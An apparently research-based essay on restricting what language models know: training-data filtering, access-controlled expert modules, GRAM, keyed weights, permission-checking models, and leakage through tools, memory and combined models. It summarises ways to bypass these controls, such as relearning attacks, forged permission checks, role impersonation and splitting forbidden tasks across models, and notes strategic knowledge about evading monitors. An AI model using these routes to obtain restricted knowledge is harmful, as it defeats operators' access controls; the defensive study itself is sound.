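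The experiment filtered out only the link between a number and a name. The models already knew a great deal about Paris, so the result doesn't show that a model can reconstruct a whole subject. Results were unreliable on harder tasks, such as identifying which two mathematical functions had produced a set of numbers. Treutlein and colleagues thought that inferences about anything dangerous would be much more complicated, and that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make them. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, and today's models are far stronger than either.

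Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, but their largest model has 1.8 billion weights, and they mainly measured how well it predicts text or answers exam questions. They say the trend could reverse, because very capable models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip through. A model that reasons at length could also derive a missing fact when somebody asks for it, as the assistant did when it worked out the volume of gas.

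People have done something similar. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country without access to secrets could design a nuclear weapon. The National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, reports that the laboratory gave the job to three recent physics graduates with no experience of weapons work and restricted them to unclassified sources. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give anything away through facial expressions. By 1967 they had a design. After their final briefing, a weapons designer told them that it would have worked, with an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima.

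All three physicists ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and the same designer doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. They had two decades of published research to draw on and knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the scientists of the 1940s did not. The filter may also have let some classified information through, since their report discusses possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the open literature. They produced only a design, and the National Security Archive notes that getting the nuclear material remains the main obstacle to building a weapon.

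The experiment still shows that secrecy gives little protection against a capable reader with a good library. Removing a design from a model's training text should delay a weak model much more than a strong one. The developer also can't remove the physics without losing most of what makes the model useful to scientists.

### Can a filter remove strategic knowledge?

All the successful experiments removed technical knowledge. The closest evidence about anything else comes from attempts to make models less toxic by filtering out offensive text. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two such projects where the filtered models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. They ran further attacks on the models from one project and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to retrain.

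They hypothesize that filtering worked for biology but not for toxicity because it suits precise facts found in a small share of documents, not general tendencies. In their view, a model can be rude or willing to go along with a harmful request without knowing anything in particular.

Strategic knowledge falls between these cases. It includes facts, such as that a busy reviewer skims the appendices, but a model can learn them from office memoirs, novels, advice columns and thousands of complaints about managers. *Deep Ignorance* removed about 8% of documents, and the medical experiments removed up to 20% of tokens at their main settings. A filter for everything that reveals how people judge, trust and overlook things would have to delete most of what people have written. The resulting model would resemble Kumar and Garrabrant's system without any model of people, and would have the same drawbacks.

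A narrower, more realistic target is strategic knowledge about the people and programs that oversee AI systems, such as how developers test models, how monitors read a model's written reasoning, and how researchers set traps by offering a model a fake chance to misbehave. Much of this appears in research papers and online discussions that a classifier could recognise about as easily as biology papers. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to such material, but they did not test this. No experiment described here has trained a model without such material and checked whether the model becomes worse at recognising a test or evading a monitor.

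Inference is likely to be a bigger problem here than in biology, because training itself gives a model evidence about its overseers. In another of Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, models trained on the results of single coin flips learned how biased each coin was. The researchers could use the probabilities the models later gave to distinguish a coin that lands heads 80% of the time from one that does so 70% of the time in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Telling these coins apart with reasonable confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined evidence from many separate examples. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a related finding that models can describe the behaviour they have been trained to show.

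Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers. If the raters prefer a confident answer to a correct one 80% of the time, the ratings contain the same kind of evidence as the coin flips, and filtering the pretraining text doesn't remove that evidence.

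## Models whose knowledge can be switched off for each request

Data filtering applies the same restrictions to every user. If a developer leaves virology out of the training text, vaccine researchers lose that knowledge along with the people who might misuse it. The developer could train a separate model for each kind of user, but four restricted subjects could require up to 16 models, one for each combination. It is cheaper to build one model with separate parts for separate material, so that the runtime can check who is asking and leave some parts out of the calculation.

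When the assistant, an ordinary model, recalled the molar mass of baking soda, there was no distinct event for a guard to check. Switching on part of a model is a distinct event that the runtime can control. The runtime can base that decision on the user's login instead of the prompt, so rewording the question can't change it.

### One expert for each group of documents

Tiwari and colleagues add modules called experts to the public model, each made of a few small extra layers. The public model's weights stay frozen, and each expert trains on only one restricted group of documents. A company can add a group later by training another expert, or remove a group by deleting its expert. In the door code example, the staff memos would have their own expert. When a visitor asks for the code, the runtime leaves that expert out, so none of the weights it uses were trained on the memos.

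Training the experts separately isn't enough, because the way the system combines permitted experts can also leak information. When dozens are permitted, the system must pick a few and decide how much weight to give each. Ordinary mixture-of-experts models do this with a router, a small component that learns from all the training text which experts suit which input. Suppose a company's restricted merger documents use the code name Falcon, mostly in contracts. The router may learn to send any question about Falcon to an expert on legal language. An employee without access to the merger documents could then ask about Falcon and get an answer that sounds like a contract. Only permitted experts ran, but different merger documents would have led to a different answer, so noninterference fails.

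Tiwari and colleagues avoid a learned router. They use BERT, an older public model, to turn the user's text into a list of numbers, and compare it with a similar list for each permitted group. The system never makes the comparison for forbidden groups. It then adds a bonus for groups with more training text, since their experts tend to be better:

score = similarity + λ × (samples in this group ÷ samples in all permitted groups),

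where λ sets the size of the bonus. If the last term counted forbidden groups as well, their size could affect which experts ran.

The system averages the next-token probabilities from the three experts with the highest scores, weighting each expert in proportion to the probability it gave the text so far. If there were only two experts and one gave the text three times the probability that the other did, their weights would be 0.75 and 0.25. This step needs no training, so forbidden documents cannot influence it.

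This guarantees exact noninterference for everything in the groups, but not for the public text the base model was trained on.

One version of the design seems to let groups that the user may not access affect which experts run. To speed up the search when there are very many groups, Tiwari and colleagues sort them into clusters in advance and search only the nearest cluster. They recalculate each cluster's centre using only the groups that the user may access, but the original sorting uses every group. A change to a forbidden group could therefore move a permitted group into another cluster, and the search could then select different experts. Few companies would need this version, since the simple search took only 0.16 seconds with 10,000 groups.

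### The gain and cost on GPT-2 and OPT

To test the design, Tiwari and colleagues treated 50 Reddit forums as groups for GPT-2 and 79 code repositories as groups for OPT, a model from Meta. They randomly drew hundreds of access policies and measured perplexity (lower is better).

With only one forum permitted, perplexity was 11.5% lower on average than with the public model alone. With all 50 permitted, it was 38% lower, compared with 48% lower for a model trained on all the forums without access control. On code, permitting every repository lowered perplexity by 44% to 62%, depending on the programming language, compared with about 75% for the model without access control. The guarantee therefore makes the model somewhat worse even for a user with access to everything.

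Running three experts at once on three processors reportedly adds at most 1.9% to the time per request and 13% to the memory used on each processor, but each request takes about three times as much computing power. The system can instead merge the experts' weights into one set before running them, but this reduces the best improvement on the Reddit data from 38% to 29%.

The speed and accuracy figures also come from different settings. The timing tests used a sample of 100 tokens to choose experts, while the accuracy tests used 10,000 by default. Many of the forums were recognisable from 128 tokens, but a few needed as many as 8,000. A user who types one short question will therefore sometimes get the wrong experts, which makes the answer worse but doesn't reveal anything forbidden.

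### Separating subjects during pretraining

To switch off knowledge of virology or hacking techniques that a base model would pick up from the web, a developer has to separate that knowledge during pretraining.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) describes GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method for switching off parts of a model's knowledge for each request. It extends selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues used to confine one subject to a few weights. GRAM confines several subjects to separate modules, which are switched on only for users allowed to use them.

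Each layer of a language model contains an MLP block. In its main experiments, GRAM keeps a full-size MLP as the core and adds a module a tenth as wide for each restricted subject. Write h_in for the numbers entering the block and Eᵢ for the calculation that part i performs. The block's output is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in),

where mᵢ is 1 if part i is on and 0 if it is off. E₁ is the core, which is always on. For everything else, the runtime can set each m according to the user's permissions. A module with m = 0 adds nothing to the output, so the model runs as if that module did not exist.

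During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts run and which weights change. These are the settings for the main experiment:

| Batch of training text | Parts that run | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| General text, four times in five | Core | Shared weights |
| General text, one time in five | Core and a random module | Shared weights and that module |
| Restricted subject, half the time | Core and that subject's module | That module |
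| Restricted subject, the other half | Core and that subject's module | That module and shared weights |

The shared weights are the core and everything outside the MLP blocks. Training on the second row adapts the core to working with a module switched on. Training on the fourth row lets the shared weights learn whatever in the restricted text is useful beyond the restricted subject, but it also puts some knowledge of that subject into weights that nobody can switch off.

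### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues judge a model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. A difference of 0.1 in loss is hard to interpret, so they convert it into an amount of training. They train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the text and fit a curve to its loss. Let L⁻¹(ℓ) be the training step at which the baseline's loss reached ℓ. For a model with loss ℓ_M, and a baseline whose final loss was ℓ_B,

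compute ratio = L⁻¹(ℓ_M) ÷ L⁻¹(ℓ_B).

If the baseline trained for 10,000 steps, and another model predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did at step 6,000, the other model's ratio for virology is 0.60. A ratio above 1 means the model predicts better than the finished baseline.

Much of a virology paper is ordinary scientific English, which a model can predict fairly well even if it never trained on papers about viruses. A ratio of 0.60 therefore does not mean that the model has 60% of the baseline's knowledge of virology. A switched-off subject should score about as low as it does in a model that never trained on that subject, and that score is usually well above zero.

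Roland and colleagues first tested this on two million computer-written children's stories, sorted into 48 topics. They restricted four topics, including alien encounters, and trained a very small model with 26 million weights. For comparison, they trained five filtered models, each with at most one of the four topics. They also tried MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. These are the average compute ratios:

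| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM is within 0.02 of filtering in every column, while a little further training almost completely reversed MaxEnt. Switching off a module also changes the stories the model writes. Given an opening in which a boy called Samuel wakes to a strange whirring outside, the model wrote about a small glowing alien in his yard when its alien module was on, and about tiny silver robots working in the fields when it was off.

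### Four dual-use subjects

The main experiment used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a fairly rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The first three are dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can help protect people or harm them. Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each subject. The general text included ordinary scientific papers, so that a low virology score would reflect missing knowledge of virology rather than unfamiliarity with the format of a paper.

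GRAM again gave results close to filtering's on general text, permitted subjects and removed subjects. Filtering took five training runs, one for each combination tested, while GRAM took one run with the same computing budget as the baseline. The four modules add about 200 million weights to the model.

Roland and colleagues tested whether the removed subjects were really gone by training each model further on about half a million tokens from each subject. They made up to 200 passes through this text and recorded the best result. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did and much better than MaxEnt.

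This attack is small, using half a million tokens, or about 1.3% of the baseline's training text on each subject. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used nearly 600 times as much text as this one. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge even from a filtered model. The result mainly matters for models that people can download, since a user who only sends requests to a company's server can't retrain the model.

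A simpler design did equally well in this experiment. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text alone, froze it, and then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each subject. These adapters closely resemble the experts that Tiwari and colleagues use. But the adapters interfered with one another, and the model predicted virology worse with all four on than with the virology adapter alone. GRAM's virology score stayed the same with all four modules on, even though they had never all been on together during training. One GRAM model can therefore serve all 16 combinations of the four subjects.

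### Training with half the labels missing

All of this relies on labels, and nobody has reliable labels for billions of web pages. Roland and colleagues therefore removed the labels from a random half of the training text and trained models with 400 million weights.

Filtering and adapters treat an unlabelled document as general text, so half of the restricted material went straight into the shared weights. GRAM instead runs and updates every part of the model on unlabelled text. With all restricted subjects off, these were the compute ratios:

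| Method | General text | Removed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |

Adapters also scored 0.85 on the subjects the developer had tried to remove. The filtered model predicted these subjects as well as the baseline did after 85% of its training. GRAM's advantage probably has the same cause as the result with Spanish stories in Shilov and colleagues' experiment: unlabelled text mostly changes the module that is already good at its subject. Roland and colleagues consider this explanation likely but haven't tested it directly.

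The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the missing labels were random. A real classifier tends to miss unusual documents, which may have less in common with what the module has already learned. A wrong label is more harmful than a missing one. If somebody labels a virology paper as general text, GRAM trains the shared weights on it like any other general document. A developer who is unsure about a document would probably do better to leave it unlabelled than to guess.

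### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, training on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They kept virology and removed the other three subjects. As the models grew, filtered models fell further behind the baseline on the removed subjects but stayed close to it on general text and virology. GRAM followed the same pattern at every size.

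They suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by getting better at language in general, which it can learn from other text. A larger model has already learned the language, so it improves by learning the subject itself, which a filtered model can't do.

Resistance to further training also seemed to improve with model size, but this is partly because the attack used the same half a million tokens at every size. That is only about 0.2% of what the 5-billion-weight baseline was trained on for each subject.

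The evidence is thinnest for the largest models, because Roland and colleagues trained only one of each kind at 2 billion and at 5 billion weights. The largest GRAM model also did suspiciously well on virology. In the smaller GRAM models, a shortcut in how the training program added up adjustments had diluted what each module learned, so they compensated by showing the models restricted text three or four times as often. They fixed the shortcut for the largest model but kept the extra text. They believe the correct result would be close to filtering, but haven't rerun the experiment. They also don't know whether the trend continues beyond 5 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards.

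### Why GRAM does not satisfy noninterference

GRAM imitates a filtered model closely, but it doesn't give the exact guarantee that Tiwari and colleagues' design can give. At the main settings, half of the restricted batches change the shared weights, and these stay on for everybody. Roland and colleagues varied this share in the experiment with children's stories:

| Restricted batches that change shared weights | General stories | Permitted topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after further training |
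|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

A developer therefore has to trade model quality against cleaner separation. Even setting the share to zero would not satisfy noninterference, because the core also depends on restricted documents indirectly. When a randomly chosen module runs during training on general text, its output affects how training adjusts the core, and that module has learned from restricted documents.

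If the staff memos were one of GRAM's restricted subjects, some of the memo batches would change the shared weights. Even with the memo module off, the model might still output the door code, 4417, in reply to a visitor. A good compute ratio could not rule this out, because four digits have almost no effect on an average over millions of tokens.

The adapter design avoids this problem because its core never trains on text labelled as restricted, so it should satisfy noninterference wherever the labels are right. In a single comparison at 200 million weights, it also removed more than GRAM, with a ratio of 0.61 against 0.69 on the removed subjects, but it did worse on the permitted subject, at 0.90 against 1.11. Adapters are the safer choice for a company's internal documents, which usually come with access lists. GRAM makes more sense for web text, where many labels will be missing and no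 exact guarantee is available anyway.

Roland and colleagues list further limits. It may be impossible for any method to separate subjects that overlap heavily. GRAM would also add complexity that AI companies may not want in their training systems. All the results measure how well models predict text, which may not fully reflect what they can do.

The most important gap may be what happens after pretraining. Roland and colleagues don't know whether training a model to follow instructions, or to please human raters, would strengthen or weaken the separation. Strategic knowledge would also be as hard to label for a module as for a filter.

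### Keeping the knowledge outside the model

A company can avoid much of this trouble by leaving its private documents in an ordinary database. For each request, the runtime searches only the documents that the user may read and puts the most relevant passages into the context. Wutschitz and colleagues favoured this design after their experiments with preprints.

They found similar results with a second collection of about 40,000 journal articles. GPT-3's perplexity when predicting abstracts was 10.9 without private documents. Further training on all the articles lowered it only to 10.6, while supplying passages from other articles by the same authors lowered it to 9.7. Passages from a randomly chosen author raised it from 10.9 to 11.2, so the benefit came from relevant information, not just a longer prompt.

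The runtime can also show the user which passages it supplied. Because these passages reach the model through its context, the runtime can label them and track where they go, as FIDES does. Wutschitz and colleagues warn that an attacker could share a false document with a user so that the system retrieves it, but the user might notice the source.

Tiwari and colleagues argue that companies will still need to train on some private data. A few retrieved passages can answer a specific question, but they're less suited to teaching a model a writing style or combining what thousands of documents say. Long prompts also make every request more expensive. Like the experts, a store doesn't remove what the public model already knows, so perfect access control over virology papers does little good if the model learned virology from the web.

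### A secret key that rearranges the weights

A runtime can't switch off modules in a model that people download and run themselves. The developer can delete the modules before release, but then researchers with a legitimate need can't use them either. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, June 2026) proposes releasing everything and giving authorised users a secret key.

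The key is a list of swaps that exchange about 5% of the model's weights with similar parts in other layers. The model works normally without the key, and applying the swaps rearranges the same weights into a second model with additional knowledge. El Feghali and colleagues first train both arrangements on public text. They then train the swappable weights on private data with the swaps applied, adding a penalty for changing how the model behaves without them.

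A model with 180 million weights recalled all 400 invented biographical facts in its keyed arrangement and none in its public one. Another model, with 650 million weights, learned Spanish only in its keyed arrangement.

El Feghali and colleagues then attacked the smaller model. They trained the public arrangement on half of the biographies, and it still recalled nothing from the other half after 100 passes. Applying 90% of the key or less was almost useless. But private training left statistical traces that partly revealed which weights the key moves, and the researchers offer no cryptographic proof that an attacker couldn't work out the rest.

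This protection is weaker than leaving a module out, because every download contains the private knowledge in scrambled form. If somebody publishes the key, the developer can't change it for copies already downloaded. The main practical advantage is that the key is small. For a model with 100 billion weights, El Feghali and colleagues estimate that the key would take up 266 kilobytes and a comparable adapter 1.9 gigabytes. An authorised laboratory can easily download 1.9 gigabytes, so a developer worried about dangerous knowledge would usually do better to leave the adapter out of the public release.

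### Training or steering a model to respect permissions

Other methods leave the knowledge in an ordinary model and try to control when the model uses it. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes out a permission check before it answers. The runtime puts the user's permissions in the model's instructions. The model then writes which permission the question requires, which ones the user has, and whether they match. After that, it either answers or refuses.

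The trained models refused nearly all unauthorised requests about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Rewording the requests to get around the check succeeded at most 0.27% of the time with two of the three models, but up to 9% of the time with the smallest model for users with no permissions.

The refusals depend on the written check. When Li and colleagues inserted a false finding that a permitted user lacked permission, refusals rose from 0% to 100%. A false approval would presumably have the opposite effect, which would make the method unsafe if an attacker can write the start of the model's reply. Getting an answer is even easier for someone who has downloaded the weights, because they can write instructions that grant every permission.

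Two related methods adjust the model's internal values as it runs, without changing its weights. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small correction for each permission level. The paper reports that, on hospital records with four staff roles and four levels of access, restricted information appeared in 0% to 2.5% of answers.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no training. The system records the model's typical internal values for each department of a company. It refuses a new request if the values for that request are too far from those of the user's own department. In borderline cases, it shifts the request's values towards that department's and away from the others'. Attacks in which a user impersonated another role succeeded about 90% of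 the time without any access rules, about 30% with rules in the prompt, and 8% to 10% with this method.

One success in ten is far too many for a secret that an attacker can request repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues chose steering because they consider a model's specialist knowledge too entangled with its general abilities to separate cleanly. GRAM's results suggest that a developer can largely separate some subjects by starting in pretraining. An operator who has only a finished model can't do this, but can still use steering to reduce accidental disclosures as long as other controls protect the real secrets.

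## How removed knowledge returns through tools, memory and other models

A developer can filter a subject out of the training text or switch off the module that contains it, but the model can still read about that subject in its context. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives the harmless example of a model from which the concept of a tiger has been perfectly removed. The model keeps "cat", "big" and "striped" because it needs them for other animals, such as zebras. If a user explains that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again for the rest of the conversation. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even after perfect removal, developers need to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

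### Giving an unlearned model a search tool

That was an argument without an experiment. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, measured the effect on Qwen-3-4B, a small open model. They used negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that makes each unwanted answer less likely than it was in the original model, and pushes less hard as the answer becomes rarer. One test, MUSE Books, covers the Harry Potter novels. The other, RWKU, covers famous people, of whom they used 100. They then connected the unlearned model to web search, Wikipedia and local databases of book passages and biographies. Higher scores mean that more of the forgotten material appeared in the answers:

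| Model | MUSE Books | RWKU |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without tools | 37.9 | 57.7 |
| Original, with tools | 43.3 | 74.6 |
| After NPO, without tools | 9.7 | 44.6 |
| After NPO, with tools | 29.8 | 68.6 |
| After NPO and a second stage of training, with tools | 15.8 | 47.5 |

On the novels, unlearning lowered the score by 28 points, and adding tools restored 20 of them. On famous people, the unlearned model with tools scored higher than the original model without them.

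Agent software also changes the prompt, which could affect the scores by itself, so Chen and colleagues ran the unlearned model in the same software with the tools disabled. Its RWKU score rose by 1.2 points, and enabling the tools added another 22.8.

Some of those 22.8 points may still have come from the weights. One question was where King, the horror writer, was born. Without tools, the unlearned model answered that Robert Louis Stevenson was born in Edinburgh. With tools, it wrote that its search had found nothing specific, then gave the correct answer, Portland, Maine, "based on general knowledge". The weights apparently still contained the birthplace after unlearning, much like the facts Deeb and Roger recovered by retraining. A model that had never learned the birthplace could have found it only in the search results.

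Chen and colleagues' remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is further training with simulated tools. The model attempts each question about the forgotten material four times, and a second model scores each whole attempt, including the searches. A refusal scores +1, a risky search that finds nothing scores −0.5, and an answer that reveals the fact scores −2. On other questions, the scoring rewards correct answers and penalises needless refusals. The training also includes 80 exercises with unrelated tools, such as a calendar, so that the model doesn't stop using tools altogether.

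The retraining greatly reduced recovery of the removed knowledge, and it worked about as well when Chen and colleagues swapped in different search tools. But the retrained agent still scored 58.3 on direct questions about famous people, compared with 55.2 for the original model without tools. Its overall RWKU score rose from 47.5 to 59.6 when the prompt required a search before answering.

Chen and colleagues designed the remedy for developers who release a model and can't control what others connect to it. An operator who controls the runtime can instead withhold the search results from the model, which works regardless of the instructions in the prompt.

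### Why another experiment found lower scores

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, obtained a very different result with web search. They used 200 invented authors and tried to remove ten of them from two models with 8 billion weights, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Three unlearning methods gave them six unlearned models. The memory was a store of notes, from which the runtime added the most relevant to each prompt. The "web" was a local collection of author profiles that the model could search. These are averages over the six models, on a scale of 0 to 100 for how closely the words of an answer match the correct one:

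| What the model could use | Forgotten authors | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 29.7 | 34.9 |
| Weights and memory | 33.7 | 56.8 |
| Weights and search | 12.9 | 17.3 |
| All three | 20.6 | 39.8 |

Memory raised the score on forgotten authors in five of the six models. Search lowered it in all six, but also halved the average score on authors that nobody had tried to remove, so something was wrong with how these models used the search tool.

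With search, between 24% and 58% of the Qwen models' answers were empty, and others were about the wrong person. Asked about the early life of Raven Marais, one model described Simon Makoni's childhood in Harare. The same models did much better when the runtime put notes directly into the prompt, so they were evidently able to use text they were given. With search, they had to write a valid request and pick out the right profile themselves.

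Lin and colleagues suggest that unlearning left the weights in conflict with the search results. They never ran the original models with search, so they can't tell whether unlearning caused the failures or the search tool would have worked badly for any model. Chen and colleagues did run that comparison, and their original model improved with tools. The scoring may also matter, because Lin and colleagues' measure penalises extra words and the one Chen and colleagues used for RWKU does not.

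It is also unclear what the stores contained. Most of Lin and colleagues' description implies that the stores covered all 200 authors, but according to one caption they held no record of the forgotten ones. If the caption is right, no search could have recovered facts about the forgotten authors, and a question about Marais could only have retrieved another author's profile. This would explain why memory added 22 points for the other authors and only 4 for the forgotten ones. But with memory, the model correctly mentioned that Marais's mother was a zoologist, which it had not done without it.

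These results therefore give no reason to think that search is safe, but they do show that a model's score without tools can be a poor guide to the complete agent's score. One unlearning method gave the Qwen model its lowest score on forgotten authors, 16.8, when the model used only its weights. With memory and search, the same model had the highest of the three Qwen scores, 36.9, although it called the search tool on only one question in 200.

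### When the model should use a forgotten fact

Sometimes an operator wants a model to use information that has been removed from its weights. For example, a company might remove a customer's records at the customer's request. If the customer later pastes those records into a conversation and asks for help with them, the model should be able to read them.

In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary unlearning often prevents this. They used the same collection of invented authors and put the correct answer in the prompt. When one prompt stated that Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, a small Gemma model treated with NPO answered Tokyo, and the same model treated with RMU, the method that scrambles internal activations, wrote nonsense. This side effect could also partly explain why memory helped only a little with the forgotten authors in Lin and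 colleagues' experiment.

Peng and colleagues fix it by adding a third term to what unlearning minimises:

J = −λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r + λ_c C.

L_f is the model's error on the material to forget, and the minus sign makes training increase it. L_r is the error on everything else. C measures how much the model's answers differ from the original model's when the prompt contains the forgotten fact. The three λ values weight the terms. The model learns to fail on questions about the forgotten fact unless the prompt contains it.

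With the fact in the prompt, the RMU version of Gemma's answer score rose from 0.00 to 0.99 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the NPO version's rose from 0.81 to 0.98. Without the fact, the NPO version's score rose from 0.19 to 0.25, so it also forgot slightly less. The benefit was smaller when the fact was in a long passage or next to contradictory statements.

Chen and colleagues train a model not to repeat a forgotten fact when it finds one, while Peng and colleagues train a model to use a forgotten fact when it is given one. In both cases, the fact reaches the model as text in its context. Whether the model may use the fact depends on who supplied it and who is asking, and the runtime has records of both. An operator with a reliable runtime could therefore choose Peng and colleagues' method and use the runtime to control which documents enter the context.

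### Old notes and combined models

An agent's memory can restore what a developer has deleted. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, call this backflow. Suppose somebody deletes a patient's record, but an earlier summary still mentions the diagnosis. The agent retrieves the summary and repeats the diagnosis in a new note, and a later round of training may put the diagnosis back into the weights.

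Their system records which notes came from which. When somebody requests a deletion, it blocks the original record, follows these links to everything derived from it, and only then changes the weights, so that the model doesn't learn the fact again from its own memory. To avoid losing good information, it keeps items that also draw on permitted records, but these could still contain the deleted fact unless somebody rewrites them. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), no method yet guarantees that a deleted entry has stopped influencing an agent.

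Missing knowledge can also come from another model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that a user can split a forbidden task between two models that are each safe alone. A strong model that refuses harmful requests does the difficult but harmless parts, and a weak model that refuses very little does the rest. On one set of programming tasks, a pair of models succeeded 43% of the time, while neither succeeded more than about 3% alone. Those models are long out of date, but success tended to rise as either model got stronger.

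Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, studied facts that no single agent has. In one example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has purchases, and a third has insurance claims. Together, their answers reveal that a customer named John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, so he may be worried about his heart.

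In tests with two of Patil and colleagues' models, agents that only reasoned before answering blocked 31% to 39% of the sensitive questions on average. When the agents shared their histories and any one of them could veto an answer, they blocked 86% to 90%, and 66% to 70% of harmless tasks still succeeded. The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan in advance, so a real attacker would probably do worse.

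An attacker can also spread the questions over separate conversations. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching past requests for ones that serve the same hidden goal, but an attacker with several accounts could avoid this. Nobody knows how common such attacks are.

Permissions combine in the same way. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examined add-on skills for agents, such as one that reads files and another that sends data over the internet. Of 211,575 pairs in which each skill passed a safety policy alone, an automatic scanner flagged 22% as breaking the policy when combined. Human reviewers confirmed about 18% of the violations they checked, which suggests the true share is nearer 4%. The operator has to check the whole set of installed skills, because checking each skill alone would miss these violations.

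### A beekeeping quiz

Suppose a company runs a live beekeeping quiz using two copies of a model with removable modules. One copy, the planner, organises the evening and chats with contestants. It runs with the beekeeping module off because the company doesn't want contestants to coax beekeeping knowledge out of it. The other copy, the specialist, runs with the module on, writes the questions and marks the answers. The system also has a search tool and a shared memory.

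FIDES treats a model's weights as public, so it would let the planner read the specialist's questions. The company therefore gives the beekeeping module its own label, "bees", and adds it to the rule:

label of reply = label of context ⊔ label of the modules that are on.

Everything the specialist writes now carries the label "bees", even a greeting, so no classifier has to decide whether a sentence is about beekeeping. The runtime keeps anything with this label out of the planner's context, except results the company chooses to release.

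When the planner requests questions, the runtime stores them and returns a variable name. The planner passes this name to the hall's screen, which shows contestants the questions. They type their answers on tablets connected to the specialist, and the planner receives each contestant's total at the end.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) points out that tools, shared memory and direct messages can each pass information on, and that the wiring between agents determines who receives it. The quiz has at least nine paths to the planner:

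| Path | Check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's own weights | Module off, with elicitation tests beforehand | Facts in the shared weights, or ones the planner can infer |
| The specialist's replies | The runtime stores them and returns a name | No direct path, if every reply goes this way |
| Quiz results | The runtime releases only totals, and counts them | A limited number of bits |
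| Search results | The runtime hides them all from the planner | No direct path; a filter by subject would miss some |
| Shared memory | Each entry and summary keeps its label | Entries with a missing or wrong label |
| Names, descriptions and error messages | The runtime takes them from a fixed list | Timing, and which steps succeed |
| Contestants' messages | Quiz answers bypass the planner | Anything a contestant types in the chat |
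| Other models | The runtime labels their replies by active modules | Subjects in a model's shared weights |
| Later training | The developer leaves out logs labelled "bees" | Beekeeping in logs without the label |

The company deliberately makes an exception for the quiz results. A mark of "right" carries only one bit, but it can confirm a whole fact. If the planner saw a contestant's answer that a queen excluder keeps the queen out of the honey boxes, marked "right", it would have a reliable fact about beekeeping, so the answers go straight to the specialist. With 20 contestants and 12 questions, individual marks could carry 240 bits. A total has 13 possible values, from 0 to 12, so 20 totals carry at most 20 × log₂ 13, or about 74 bits. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that record how much information an output carries about its source, which could include this count.

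Descriptions of stored results are an easily overlooked way for removed knowledge to return. SPA's planner relies on them to reuse results, and Girrens and Wang report that, with label checks on, later requests retrieved an available result in about 90% of the cases that needed it. But a specialist that writes the description could put a beekeeping fact in it, so the runtime should write it instead, using something like "questions, round 2". Tool descriptions can carry information in the same way. SPA has an optional mode in which the planner states what kind of tool it needs without seeing the installed ones, but the system often fails to find a match.

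Shared memory can lose a label by accident. An agent often saves a short summary instead of a full record, and *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the summary can omit the source that made the text untrustworthy. The paper's rule is that a summary must never have more authority than its source. The same rule works for "bees". *MemLineage* (2026) attaches labels to memory entries, so the labels persist across sessions.

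Under strict labels, one note about bees is enough to hide a summary of ten notes from the planner, even if it needs the other nine to set up the hall. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread between agents that remember everything they receive. Their simulation used abstract tasks of up to 20 tool calls and no language models.

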